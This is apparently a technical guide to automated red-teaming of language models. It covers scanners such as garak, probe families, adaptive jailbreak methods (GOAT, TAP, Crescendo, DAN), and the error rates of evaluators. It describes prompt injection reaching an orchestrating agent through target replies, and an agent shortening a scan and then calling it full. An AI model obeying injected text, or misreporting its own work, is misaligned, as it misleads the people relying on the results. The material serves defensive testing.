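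Suppose the attacks would succeed on 20 of 80 requests, but 40 of the requests return only errors. If the successes are evenly spread, the scan finds 10 and reports an ASR of 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. Among the requests that reached the model, the rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The model would therefore pass a release limit of 15%. If every request returned an error, the ASR would be zero.

Red Hat documents the rule, but the false pass is inferred from it. The conditions for a false pass are fairly common. Red Hat (2026) notes that a model's address is often open during development but protected in production, where the scanner may need an access token. A scan that worked last week can therefore run into errors after the model moves to production or a token expires.

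A fixed job can fail in this way too, but an agent can also shorten the scan. After a timeout, it might drop the slow probes or ask for one reply instead of five, and later describe the result as a full scan. This too is a deduction, based on the agent's control of the settings and its role in writing the summary.

A program can catch most such cases by counting replies. If the configuration asks for 80 requests with two replies each, the first round should produce 160. The program should count errors separately from refusals and declare the run invalid if too many replies are missing. A harmless question at the start and end of the run shows whether the model was answering at those times. Running the same configuration on a weak model that is known to fail also helps, since a score of zero there would mean the scan itself is broken.

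Besides `completed` and `failed`, EvalHub has the status `partially_failed` for jobs in which some benchmarks ran and others did not. A build script that stops the release only on `failed` would miss these jobs. If the cluster uses a queue, more urgent work can displace a scan that EvalHub still shows as `running`. The risk assessment has no time limit unless the team sets one.

### Summaries that depart from the log

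Most people will read the agent's summary and not the log, so errors in the summary matter a lot. Even an accurate summary can mislead if it gives only a headline number. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85% for Llama 4 Scout, while their breakdown of outcomes labels 59.5% of the attacks as jailbreaks. The two figures probably use different definitions of success, so the gap is not evidence that the agent invented anything. But someone who read only the 85% figure would get a much worse impression of the model.

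A language model can also miscount, leave out a failed probe or turn a tentative finding into a firm one. To prevent such errors, an ordinary program can calculate every number from the log while the agent writes only the explanation. Dreadnode's platform records each prompt, reply, transform and score, and links each finding to the conversation behind it. Such a link lets a reviewer check a serious claim in a minute or two.

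The agent should be able to read this log but not change it. Access in EvalHub depends on roles, and the example role in the documentation lets its holder create, update and delete evaluations. An agent that only submits scans and reads results doesn't need permission to update or delete them. However, EvalHub uses the same permission for cancelling a job and erasing its record, so a team that wants the agent to stop runaway scans should keep a copy of the logs somewhere the agent can't reach.

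### Replies that act as instructions

Prompt injection can reach an orchestrating agent through the target's replies, because the scan pushes the target to produce bad text. A reply might state that the test is over and the model has passed, or tell the reader to download a file. If the agent treats this as an instruction, the target's output controls the scan. The same could happen earlier, when the agent reads a model's description on the Hub, because the model's uploader wrote that description.

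By analogy with other applications, an agent that runs scans may be vulnerable to prompt injection. Red Hat gives the example of a malicious prompt that tricks an agent into running a destructive database command. A judge model in a fixed scan can be tricked the same way, but the direct damage is a wrong label. An agent that can run programs could delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

One defence is to show the agent only labels and totals, but then it cannot catch the evaluator's mistakes. As a compromise, a second language model without tools could read the replies and answer in a fixed format, such as a category and a number. An injected instruction might still corrupt that answer, but it would be much less likely to reach anything that can run a command.

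Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. The agent and its scripts can run in a container, a closed-off environment on the machine, with no passwords and no access to the company's files. EvalHub similarly runs the evaluation program for its own jobs in one container and keeps the credentials for its server and result stores in another, because the program may execute code that a user supplied. The example role also lets an agent register new evaluation programs, each with its own software image, which could bring unfamiliar code onto the cluster.

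Network limits should allow connections only to the models that the scan needs. This is especially important for an agent like Dreadnode's, which runs code it has just written. An assistant that uses Garak-MCP may also have command-line access from another source, so a short list of scanner tools does not guarantee that its actions are limited to scanning. Red Hat is previewing a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls for prompt injection and leaks of personal data, but it can check only the calls that pass through it.

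Spending needs its own limit because an agent can keep launching attacks that each require many calls. The Llama 4 Scout study involved 7,727 tries, or about 23,000 language model calls if each try called the attacker, the target and the judge once. EvalHub's optional queue can restrict processors, memory and GPUs, but those quotas don't cap the bill from an outside model provider. The spending cap belongs in the provider's account settings, where the agent has no permission to raise it.

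## How are the tests chosen, and what does an agent change?

Every test takes time to run on the model, so even a large scan leaves some tests out. The default configuration of NVIDIA's garak service makes about 29,000 requests to the target, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*. If each reply is 300 tokens long, generating all the replies takes almost two and a half hours at 1,000 tokens a second and more than three days at 30 tokens a second.

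### From the default set to a threat model

The simplest choice is to accept the scanner's defaults. According to garak's reference documentation, each probe has an `active` setting that determines whether a default run includes it, although the project page describes the default as all known probes. NVIDIA's table for release 25.9.0 lists some 150 probes, about half of which run by default. Many of the others are longer versions of default probes, and a few need a target that accepts images or sound.

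A user who knows what to look for can name a single probe or a whole family. NVIDIA suggests using garak's tiers, which rank probes by importance, to choose a small sample of the catalogue. A low pass rate in tier 1 may be a problem for any model, while in tier 3 its significance depends heavily on how the model is used. Tier 9 is for duplicates, deprecated probes and tests that aren't adversarial. Garak's developers argue that probes for security risks should rank above probes for rude output.

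The labels don't fully follow that argument. NVIDIA's table puts one probe for ethnic slurs in tier 1. The developers say that encoding probes generally belong in tier 3, but the table has most of them in tier 2 and three in tier 1. A wrapper that runs "tier 1" could therefore run different tests after an update, so saving the probes' names is safer.

Some teams choose tests that match a published list of risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks for language-model applications, and MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. Users can select garak probes by tag, and garak's release notes give the example `owasp:llm01`, the tag for prompt injection. Giskard's commercial scanner also covers OWASP categories, and Giskard's *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025) adds business failures to them. This kind of choice is easy to explain to an auditor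 who already knows the list.

However, the tags need checking. In the 2025 OWASP list, LLM06 is excessive agency, the risk that an AI agent has more power to act than it should. garak's probe for tool-using agents links to that entry, but its OWASP tags are LLM01, LLM07 and LLM08, probably because they follow an older numbering. A team that selected `owasp:llm06` would miss the probe. Dreadnode's platform avoids this problem by attaching OWASP and ATLAS labels to findings after the run, so it doesn't use the labels to choose the tests.

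A threat model describes who might attack an application, how they could reach it and what they would gain. Suppose a company uses a Hub model to sort job applications. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV, and garak has a probe for this. An applicant could also try to extract details about other candidates, but the company would have to write that test itself because it depends on the company's records. Tests for malware requests hardly matter, since an applicant would gain nothing from making them.

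Brokman and colleagues recommend a broad catalogue of tests, such as garak's, for organisations with many different uses, and tailored tests for firms with a single product. Giskard's *Release Notes* describe a service in which AI agents do the tailoring. They explore the application, build a model of its risks and run attacks based on that model. A person should read the risk model before the attacks start, because the scan will not test for any risk missing from it, and the results will not show the omission.

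### What the probe families test

| Family | What the probes test | Examples in garak |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Whether the model reproduces training text or sends private conversation elsewhere | `leakreplay`, `divergence`, `xss` |
| Prompt injection | Whether untrusted text overrides the application's instructions | `promptinject`, `latentinjection`, `encoding` |
| Harmful compliance | Whether the model fulfils requests that it should refuse | `malwaregen`, `dan`, `grandma`, `phrasing` |
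| False claims | Whether the model accepts or invents falsehoods | `misleading`, `snowball` |
| Invented packages | Whether generated code imports software that doesn't exist | `packagehallucination` |
| Offensive language | Whether the model produces slurs, bullying or other toxic text | `lmrc`, `continuation`, `realtoxicityprompts` |
| Output that attacks other software | Whether the model writes commands that a database, template engine or terminal would execute | `exploitation`, `ansiescape` |

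The names of the probe families suggest broader tests than the families contain. For example, the `leakreplay` probes use passages from newspapers and novels, including the Harry Potter books. Some probes remove a word from a passage and others cut the passage short, and the detector checks whether the model supplies the original text. A hit suggests that the model has memorised published text. It doesn't show whether the model has memorised customer records used for fine-tuning, so a team would need a similar test built from those records.

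The `xss` probes test for another kind of leak by trying to make the model write an image's web address that contains private text from the conversation. If the chat window loads the image, it sends that text to whoever owns the address. An application that never loads outside images is not exposed to this attack, even if the model fails the test.

The `latentinjection` probes put the hostile instruction inside a document that the model has to work on, such as a report, a legal text or a passage for translation, so they are the closest match for an application with retrieval. `promptinject` puts the instruction in the user's own prompt, so it tests more directly whether users can override the developer's instructions.

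Unlike the other tests, those for false claims look for failures that can happen without an attacker. One `snowball` probe contains a request for a flight connection that doesn't exist, which an honest customer could also make. The `snowball` probes about prime numbers and fictitious senators are off by default. The package probes cover Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust, so a coding assistant for another language needs its own test.

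### Static and adaptive probes

A static probe sends a fixed list of prompts, while an adaptive probe writes each new prompt based on the target's earlier replies. Derczynski and colleagues call audits with a set plan brittle because such audits cover only a small part of what a user might type. To address this, they built `atkgen`, in which an attacker model holds a conversation with the target. They trained the attacker on conversations that had previously led models to fail. The version that tries to provoke toxic language runs by default.

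Some other default probes reuse prompts from adaptive attacks without adapting them to the model being tested. For the rewriting attack TAP, garak's default is `TAPCached`, which sends prompts saved from an earlier search, while the live search is off. The same is true of two other automatic attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The saved prompts take little compute and are repeatable, but they weren't tailored to the current target, so a model that resists `TAPCached` might still fail under live TAP.

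Version 0.15.0 of garak added two newer adaptive probes, according to Suphi Cankurt's review of the tool, *Garak* (2026). Both are off by default. One implements GOAT, a method that Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues introduced in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2025). They argued that most automated methods don't reflect how ordinary users exploit a long conversation, and that manual testing does but is slow and often expensive.

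In the implementation for garak, the attacker model first comments on the target's last reply, then chooses a strategy and writes the next prompt. The target receives only that prompt. A judge model ends the conversation if the attack succeeds. Otherwise, the conversation ends after five turns.

By default, the GOAT probe picks five goals at random from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, so two default runs can test different goals. Each goal accounts for a fifth of the result. Using a fixed list of goals removes this difference, but the attacker model will still word its prompts differently each time.

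The cost of such a probe can rise steeply. garak continues the conversation from every different reply to a prompt. With five goals and five different replies each time, the five turns would need

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 prompts.

garak has a cap to prevent this. At 256 prompts per goal, it would stop the probe at 1,280, partway through the fifth turn. Each prompt also needs work from the attacker, and the judge has to read the replies. Because a conversation ends early when an attack succeeds, a model that resists well costs more to test than one that fails at once.

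garak's developers advise against using a single model as attacker, target and judge because this can lead to missed failures. A team with only one graphics card may be tempted to do so.

Agent Breaker, garak's probe for tool-using agents, chooses its tests based on the target's tools. It reads a list of those tools or asks the target for one. An attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and makes up to five attempts to exploit it. Each attempt starts a new conversation, but the attacker can see its earlier failures. This can find failures that no fixed prompt would, such as a file reader that opens files outside its folder. If the target leaves a tool out of its answer, the probe won't test that tool, so it is better for a team that knows the tools to supply the list.

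Static probes are better for comparing models or checking a new release because the prompts stay the same and their number is known in advance, though the replies may vary. Adaptive probes are better for finding out whether a determined user could get past a model's safeguards. To repeat an adaptive finding, a tester can save the successful conversation and send the same prompts again as a static test.

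### Three meanings of coverage

"Broad coverage" can mean that a scan uses many prompts, tests for many types of weakness, or covers a large share of the application's real risks. The number of prompts is the easiest of the three to measure but probably the least informative.

In the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues, garak had by far the most prompts of the four scanners, with 3,947. Of these, 2,852 (72%) were in one category, "context and continuation", which mostly tests for biased and offensive text. Only 252 tested whether a model would generate harmful code, and 41 came from attacks that use a model's gradients, which measure how each change to a prompt affects the output.

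The uneven distribution also affects the score. According to garak's own evaluators, GPT-4o had an ASR of 11% in the large category, 55% for jailbreaks, 50% for gradient-based attacks and 65% for harmful code. If those rates held for every prompt in each category, the overall ASR would be about 24%, while an average that weighted the categories equally would be about 45%. Both averages are valid, but someone worried about harmful code would learn little from the 24%.

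Counting types of weakness is better, though the count depends on how types are defined. Thirteen of garak's default probes differ only in how they encode the text, for example as Morse code or Braille. *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025) announces Giskard's commercial scanner, which has just over 40 probes. Garak has about 150, but that doesn't make its catalogue almost four times as broad.

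Each type of test also needs enough prompts. garak's *Writing a Probe* suggests thirty prompts as a reasonable minimum for a new probe and discourages probes that closely repeat existing ones. A scan with a tick beside every OWASP category may have run only one small probe for each.

The share of real risks that a scan tests matters most, and no scanner can calculate it alone. If the company with the job-application assistant lists eight serious risks and its scan tests three, it has covered 37.5% of the list, whether it sent 300 prompts or 30,000. A company that forgot half its risks would get a misleadingly high percentage, so naming the five untested risks is more useful than reporting the percentage.

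### How an agent picks the next test

An orchestrating agent can choose tests during the scan. Dheekonda and colleagues give the rules by which their agent recommends attacks when the operator is unsure:

- For an unknown target, it suggests TAP or PAIR, a similar method of repeated rewriting, to search broadly.
- If the target resists single prompts, it moves to conversations, for example with Crescendo, which starts harmlessly and escalates.
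- For a model that reasons before it answers, it suggests an attack on the reasoning.
- If the operator wants many different failures, it suggests Rainbow Teaming, a search that rewards variety as well as success.
- For a target that uses tools, it tests the tools and the trust between cooperating agents.

These rules are sensible, and a newcomer could follow most of them without an agent, but an agent can apply them immediately and remember what has already failed. Dheekonda and colleagues say that the agent's recommendations draw on data about each attack, including how many queries it needs. They acknowledge that they have not tested the agent's choices against those of experts, which would take controlled experiments.

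Their study of Llama 4 Scout gives some reason to doubt the first rule. TAP, the attack the rule recommends running first, succeeded 96% of the time and needed an average of 25.4 tries per goal. Crescendo succeeded 100% of the time with an average of 9.4 tries, and a third attack, GAP, did so with 8.6. These success rates are hard to reconcile with the study's overall rate of 85%, but TAP needed far more tries than the other two. Results from one model aren't enough to decide which attack should come first in general.

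An agent that follows its successes may also neglect other families of tests. If role-play works early on, the agent can use the rest of its budget on variations of role-play and never test for data leakage. This approach is effective for breaking a model but gives a poor survey of its weaknesses. A minimum number of tests per family would prevent the largest gaps in coverage.

Choosing different tests for each model also means their overall scores can't be compared. Suppose two models are equally weak, each with an ASR of 10% on prompt injection and 40% on harmful compliance. On the first model, the agent divides its tests evenly between the two categories and reports an overall ASR of 25%. On the second, an early success leads it to use 80% of its tests on harmful compliance, and it reports 34%. The second model looks worse only because more of its tests were in the category where both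 models are weaker.

### A fixed core and an adaptive remainder

A team can keep its scores comparable and still let an agent explore by dividing the replies it collects between a fixed set of tests and the agent. With 3,000 replies per release, for example, it could use 2,000 on a fixed core of five families, with 80 prompts per family and five replies to each prompt, and leave the other 1,000 for the agent. At the averages from the Llama 4 Scout study, those 1,000 replies would cover about 39 goals with TAP or 106 with Crescendo, and fewer on a model that resists better.

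The results for two releases might look like this:

| Release | Hits in the core | Hits in the adaptive part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 160 of 3,000 (5.3%) |
| Second | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 260 of 3,000 (8.7%) |

The second release did slightly better on the same tests, but its combined score is worse because the agent found an attack that worked and kept using it. The combined column should therefore not appear in a report. The 180 adaptive hits still need attention, and the team can check whether the weakness is new by sending the successful prompts to the first release. If they work there too, the earlier scan missed it.

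Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for developers of AI agents, recommends keeping successful attacks as a regression suite, which is a set of past failures to retest after each change. This suite is best kept separate from the core tests, because its prompts were chosen for having succeeded against one particular model and would make that model look weak beside a competitor that the agent had never attacked.

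Two-thirds for the core seems reasonable when scanning regular releases of the same model, mainly to check whether something got worse. A larger adaptive share makes more sense for a first look at an unfamiliar model, because there is no earlier score to compare with.

### Whether public tests go stale

Anyone can download garak's prompts, including the developers of the models it tests. Derczynski and colleagues warned in 2024 that benchmarks lose value faster in security than elsewhere, because defenders work to score well on known attacks without becoming safer against new ones. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much it has happened with scanner prompts.

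garak's own catalogue might seem to supply some. The `dan` family consists largely of prompts that users wrote to give ChatGPT an unrestricted persona, and in NVIDIA's table 14 of its 19 probes are in tier 9 and off by default. But tier 9 also includes duplicates, and a collection of similar prompts from the internet remains in tier 1. The developers may have been tidying up.

Public jailbreaks still worked in 2024. Brokman and colleagues recorded success rates of 39% to 73% for garak's jailbreak prompts on four models, though the evaluators made many mistakes. More recently, attacks on Llama 4 Scout that encoded the request in Base64, a long-known trick, succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 80% for unencoded attacks. Training against encoded requests could explain why the trick no longer helped, but the evidence for this is weak because the model may also have had trouble reading the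 encoded text.

A team can test whether the public prompts have gone stale by writing new prompts for the same weaknesses. If a model's attack success rate (ASR) is 2% on the public prompts and 14% on the new ones, the model may have learned the public set, or the new prompts may be stronger attacks. To check, the team can send both sets to a model released before the public prompts appeared. If both sets succeed about equally often against that model, training on the public set becomes the more likely explanation.

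Adaptive probes are harder to train against because they write new prompts, but their goals may still be public, as they are in garak's GOAT probe. A developer could train a model to refuse those goals in any wording without protecting it against similar ones. Testers can easily replace the default goals with private ones.

Teams can also spoil their own tests by training on them. Dreadnode's platform exports successful attacks in a format intended partly for fine-tuning models to refuse them. This is a good use of the findings, but a later scan with the same prompts will mostly show whether the model has memorized them. The team should therefore keep some of the successful prompts out of the training data. If the model is local, the team can also keep its private tests on its own machines, whereas a hosted model's provider may see every prompt.

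### Languages other than English

Dheekonda and colleagues translate attacks because most safety training uses English text. Two of their most serious findings on Llama 4 Scout, a phishing email and a ransomware program, came from attacks that also adapted the language. An English-only scan may therefore underestimate the risk even for an English-language product, because an attacker can use any language the model understands.

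Each garak probe is either for one language or independent of language. GOAT and Agent Breaker are both for English. The catalogue has probes with French and Chinese text, but these test whether hidden instructions can disrupt a translation, not whether the model behaves safely with users who write in French or Chinese.

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues recorded no support in garak for languages other than English. garak's *Translation Support* now describes a setting for the target's language and two translators. One translates the prompt into that language, and the other translates the reply back so that a detector written for English can process it. The translators can be models on the user's own machine or outside services such as DeepL, which garak's *langservice* lists. A team with confidential prompts would prefer the local models.

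Translation can introduce errors in both directions. If it garbles an attack, the model may give a harmless answer to a prompt that makes no sense, and the scan will count a pass. When the reply is translated back, a detector that looks for an exact phrase can miss it if the translator chose a synonym. Both problems are likely to be worst for languages with little training data, where the model's refusals also tend to be weakest. A low ASR in such a language is weak evidence of safety until a fluent speaker has read a sample of the translated prompts and the original replies.

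## How does the pipeline decide that an attack succeeded, and how often is it wrong?

A scan can produce tens of thousands of replies, so software labels them, according to garak's *Understanding detectors*. This software, the evaluator, can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a successful one (a false negative). Both errors change the attack success rate (ASR), even though the target's replies stay the same.

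### Three ways to judge a reply

**String-matching** evaluators search a reply for particular words or patterns. Some look for the text that the attack was meant to produce. Others, such as garak's `MitigationBypass`, look for a refusal and count the attack as a success if they don't find one. According to garak's documentation, the refusal phrases in `MitigationBypass` come from ChatGPT replies in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations used to train the Vicuna models. If another developer's model refuses in words that aren't on the list, the detector counts the refusal as a successful attack. String matching takes almost no compute, less than the other methods, and always gives the same reply the same label.

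A **classifier** is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as toxic and non-toxic. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that toxicity is a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded. A reply can insult the user without answering the request, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language. Other classifiers test for success more directly. HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, uses a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to recognise whether a reply shows a specified harmful behaviour.

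A judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to label replies. garak has two, `Refusal` and `Jailbreak`. According to garak's documentation, `Refusal` checks whether the target refused, and `Jailbreak` checks whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. The choice of judge matters for a model that often produces harmless nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

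A scanner can combine these types. IBM's red-teaming tool, ARES, offers keyword evaluators, language-model judges and garak's detectors, as its *Evaluators Reference* shows.

Brokman and colleagues give harmless examples of both errors. In one test, a prompt instructed the model to adopt a persona and begin its answers with the persona's name and a colon. The model adopted the persona but left out the colon. garak's string matcher required the colon, so it recorded a failed attack, a false negative.

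Giskard produced the false positive. The prompt asked for help hacking a school's computer system, and the target refused. But a language model had earlier written a list of requirements for the target's answers, and one was that they include a way to report problems. The refusal didn't include one, so the judge counted it as a vulnerability.

### The first measurement, in 2024

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts in total. They then labelled 1,045 replies by hand and compared their labels with the evaluators' labels.

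The largest margin of error was 26%, for garak's "context and continuation" tests on Command R. This corresponds to the study's 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. On GPT-4o, the margin of error for the same tests was 13.2%, larger than the attack success rate of 11%.

The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable on average, but they made mistakes that a string matcher would not. In one PyRIT conversation, the target gave both a refusal and a set of instructions. The judge detected the instructions but treated any refusal as a failed attack.

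The researchers left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous. This made their labels more reliable but probably made the evaluators look better than they would in a real scan. The scanners have also changed a good deal since the study, when garak was still at version 0.9.

### One set of replies, two evaluators

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested garak 0.13.2, a more recent version. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. They scanned each model three times at temperature 0, which produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs.

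garak's default evaluators labelled every reply. Most of garak's built-in evaluators (82%) follow fixed rules. Grok 4.1 then labelled the same replies, using one general definition of a successful attack for all categories. The researchers compared the two sets of labels with the disagreement rate:

D = number of replies that the two evaluators label differently ÷ number of replies.

The two ASRs can differ by at most D. If each evaluator flags 20 of 100 replies, but they both flag only 10 of the same replies, both ASRs are 20%. The evaluators still disagree on 20 replies, so D is also 20%. Matching ASRs therefore don't show that two evaluators agree about individual attacks.

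D was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% for `continuation` to 97% for `misleading`. Two evaluators that each labelled a random half of the replies as successful attacks would disagree about 50% of the time. The 97% rate therefore suggests that the two evaluators used almost opposite definitions of success in `misleading`, although Erez and colleagues describe the six worst categories as nearly random.

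To find out which evaluator was right more often, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 categories with high disagreement. It saw the probe's goal, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier labels. Taking its labels as correct, garak's default evaluators had an average accuracy of 72% and Grok had 89%. The categories varied widely:

| garak category | Default evaluators | Grok 4.1 |
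|---|---|---|
| `misleading` | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| `malwaregen` | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| `divergence` | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| `topic` | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| `dan` | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| `tap` | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| `leakreplay` | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| `packagehallucination` | 90.3% | 96.3% |

Changing only the evaluators in the first three rows would close about 60% of the gap between the two averages. Both evaluators did badly on `topic`, which tests whether a model will discuss controversial subjects, and that probe may need a clearer definition of success.

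The default evaluators were more accurate in four categories: `leakreplay`, `tap`, the probe for known spam and virus signatures, and, by a tiny margin, `ansiescape`. This makes sense for `leakreplay` and the signature probe, which check for a known passage and a known string, because string matching is good at detecting both.

Labeling with Grok added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost between $14 and $15, and most of that extra money improved accuracy very little. When the researchers replaced the evaluators with Grok one by one, starting with those where accuracy could improve most, accuracy reached 81.9% for 15 cents and 88.6% for $1.66. It peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when Grok replaced the rest. Nearly half of the input tokens came from `latentinjection` because its prompts are long.

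Using several judges didn't help either. A majority vote among Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, a little worse than Grok alone.

### How far to trust those accuracy figures

The study's weakness is that its reference labels came from another language model, GPT-5.2. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand as a check, and GPT-5.2 agreed with him on 93% of them. If GPT-5.2 was wrong on 7% of all replies, the true accuracy of the default evaluators could be anywhere from 65% to 79%, and Grok's from 82% to 96%. Grok would still be more accurate, though possibly not by much.

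The check also covered an average of only eight replies in each of the 25 categories, and one author, who had helped design the study, labeled them all. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the attack as a success and the author did not. Seven of those 10 were in the `encoding` and `ansiescape` categories. If Grok tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-5.2, the study would count those mistakes as correct labels.

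The figures for invented packages are especially uncertain because garak's default detector looks up each package name in an index, while GPT-5.2 received only the goal, the prompt and the reply. Where they disagreed about whether a package exists, the detector may well have been right, so its real accuracy in this category could be higher than 90.3%.

### False positives and false negatives in two benchmarks

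Two error rates show whether an evaluator makes a model look too weak or too safe. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the evaluator counts as successes, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks that it misses. An accuracy figure such as 89% combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show which way the evaluator is biased. Two jailbreak benchmarks published both rates in 2026, and one's evaluator tends to make models look too weak while the other's tends to make them look too safe.

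| Benchmark | FPR | FNR | Replies labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | 2.3% | 23.6% | 600 |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark | 37.9% | 16.4% | 859 |

The first comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score each reply on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three scores were high enough. The evaluator had few false positives but missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks, probably because this rule is strict. It missed 33.3% of them in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so even an average for one benchmark can be misleading about a single subject.

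The rates reflect a second round of labelling, in which reviewers relabelled the 84 replies on which the evaluator and the human had disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This lowered the false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The review corrected some human mistakes, but it could only lower the measured error rates, because nobody rechecked the 516 replies on which the evaluator and the human had agreed, and some of those labels may also have been wrong.

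MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, accepted many more false positives. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that they tuned their evaluator to miss as few harmful replies as possible, which tends to produce more false positives. Their 859 labels are less reliable than that number suggests. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe-response rates as precise.

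### Which judging method works best

Mu's comparison from September 2026 is a more direct guide for garak users because it includes the method behind garak's `Jailbreak` judge. By default, that judge follows the instructions from JailbreakBench, which ask for a single overall verdict. Mu tested JailbreakBench and five other evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, JailbreakQR (400 replies) and JailMeter-Eva (330 replies, with plain refusals removed). All the evaluators except HarmBench used the same judge model, so the differences among those five come mainly from their methods.

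JADES was the most accurate, with 92.3% on the first set and 95.2% on the second. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. StrongReject came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

JailbreakBench did much worse. Its accuracy on JailMeter-Eva was 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. That works out to about 30 false alarms among about 85 flagged replies, based on Mu's figures. Accuracy hides this problem because 257 of the 330 replies were failed attacks, and each one the evaluator left unflagged counted as correct.

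JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, so the dataset may reflect that team's idea of what counts as a success. But JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, which comes from a team with a competing evaluator, and this makes the result more convincing. Both datasets are in English, so the ranking may not hold for other languages.

garak users can change the judge's instructions. Asking for several specific checks instead of one verdict seems worth trying, provided the team tests the new instructions on replies that people have labelled.

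### Correcting the attack success rate

If a team knows its evaluator's error rates, it can estimate how many attacks really succeeded. Let *p* be the true ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator catches, or 1 − FNR. The evaluator's hits consist of the successes it catches plus the failures it flags by mistake:

observed rate = TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*).

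Subtracting FPR from both sides gives

observed rate − FPR = (TPR − FPR)·*p*,

and dividing by (TPR − FPR) gives the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges.

With the Leaderboard's error rates, the TPR is 76.4%. An observed ASR of 20% then implies

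*p* = (0.20 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.24,

or about 24%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 239 would have succeeded. The evaluator would catch 183 of them and wrongly flag 17 of the 761 failures, for a total of 200 hits.

With MLCommons' rates, the TPR is 83.6%, and an observed ASR of 50% implies

*p* = (0.50 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ 0.26.

About half of the reported successes would be false alarms.

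A build job can set its limit using the same relationship, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses to convert a limit on the true failure rate into one on the observed rate. To stop releases with a true ASR above 15%, a team would set the observed limit at 13.4% with the Leaderboard's error rates and 44.8% with MLCommons', so using 15% for both would apply very different standards. These conversions don't allow for chance, so a cautious team would set its limit somewhat lower.

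### When the correction fails

**The correction is unreliable when the evaluator is barely better than guessing.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the formula requires a TPR higher than the FPR. The formula also divides by the difference between the two, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when that difference is small. For example, if the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 50%, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

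**The error rates come from different replies than the ones being scored.** In MLCommons' own results, the evaluator flagged 11.08% of replies to ordinary harmful requests and 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. An evaluator with a false positive rate of 37.9% should flag about 37.9% of replies even if no attack succeeds. Putting 18.65% into the formula therefore gives an impossible true rate of −42%.

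The likely explanation is that the 859 labelled replies were harder to judge than those in the full benchmark. An evaluator produces fewer false alarms on plain refusals than on strange or partly compliant replies, so its FPR depends on the mix of replies. This also makes it risky to reuse an FPR from another team's scan. Even within one team's scans, the errors can differ between targets, sometimes by enough to reverse a ranking.

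Software that restricts the corrected rate to between 0% and 100% can hide this kind of failure, because it would report −42% as 0%. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within the permitted limits of a task, restricts the corrected rate in this way but gives the uncorrected estimate as its main result. It uses the corrected figure to check how much judge error could matter.

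The correction is less reliable when the observed ASR is close to zero. With the Leaderboard's error rates, an observed ASR of 3% gives a corrected rate of 0.9%, but the FPR of 2.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 4.4%. If the FPR is 4.4%, false alarms alone would produce more than the observed 3%, and if it is 1.1%, the true rate could be almost 3%. The correction is steadier at higher rates but still far from exact. For an observed ASR of 20%, the ends of the Leaderboard's intervals give corrected rates from 20% to 27%.

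A reported success rate of 0% can be the most misleading result, because an evaluator that can't recognise a certain type of success reports zero no matter how often that type occurs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), language-model judges of agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The paper concludes that a 0% result puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the replies.

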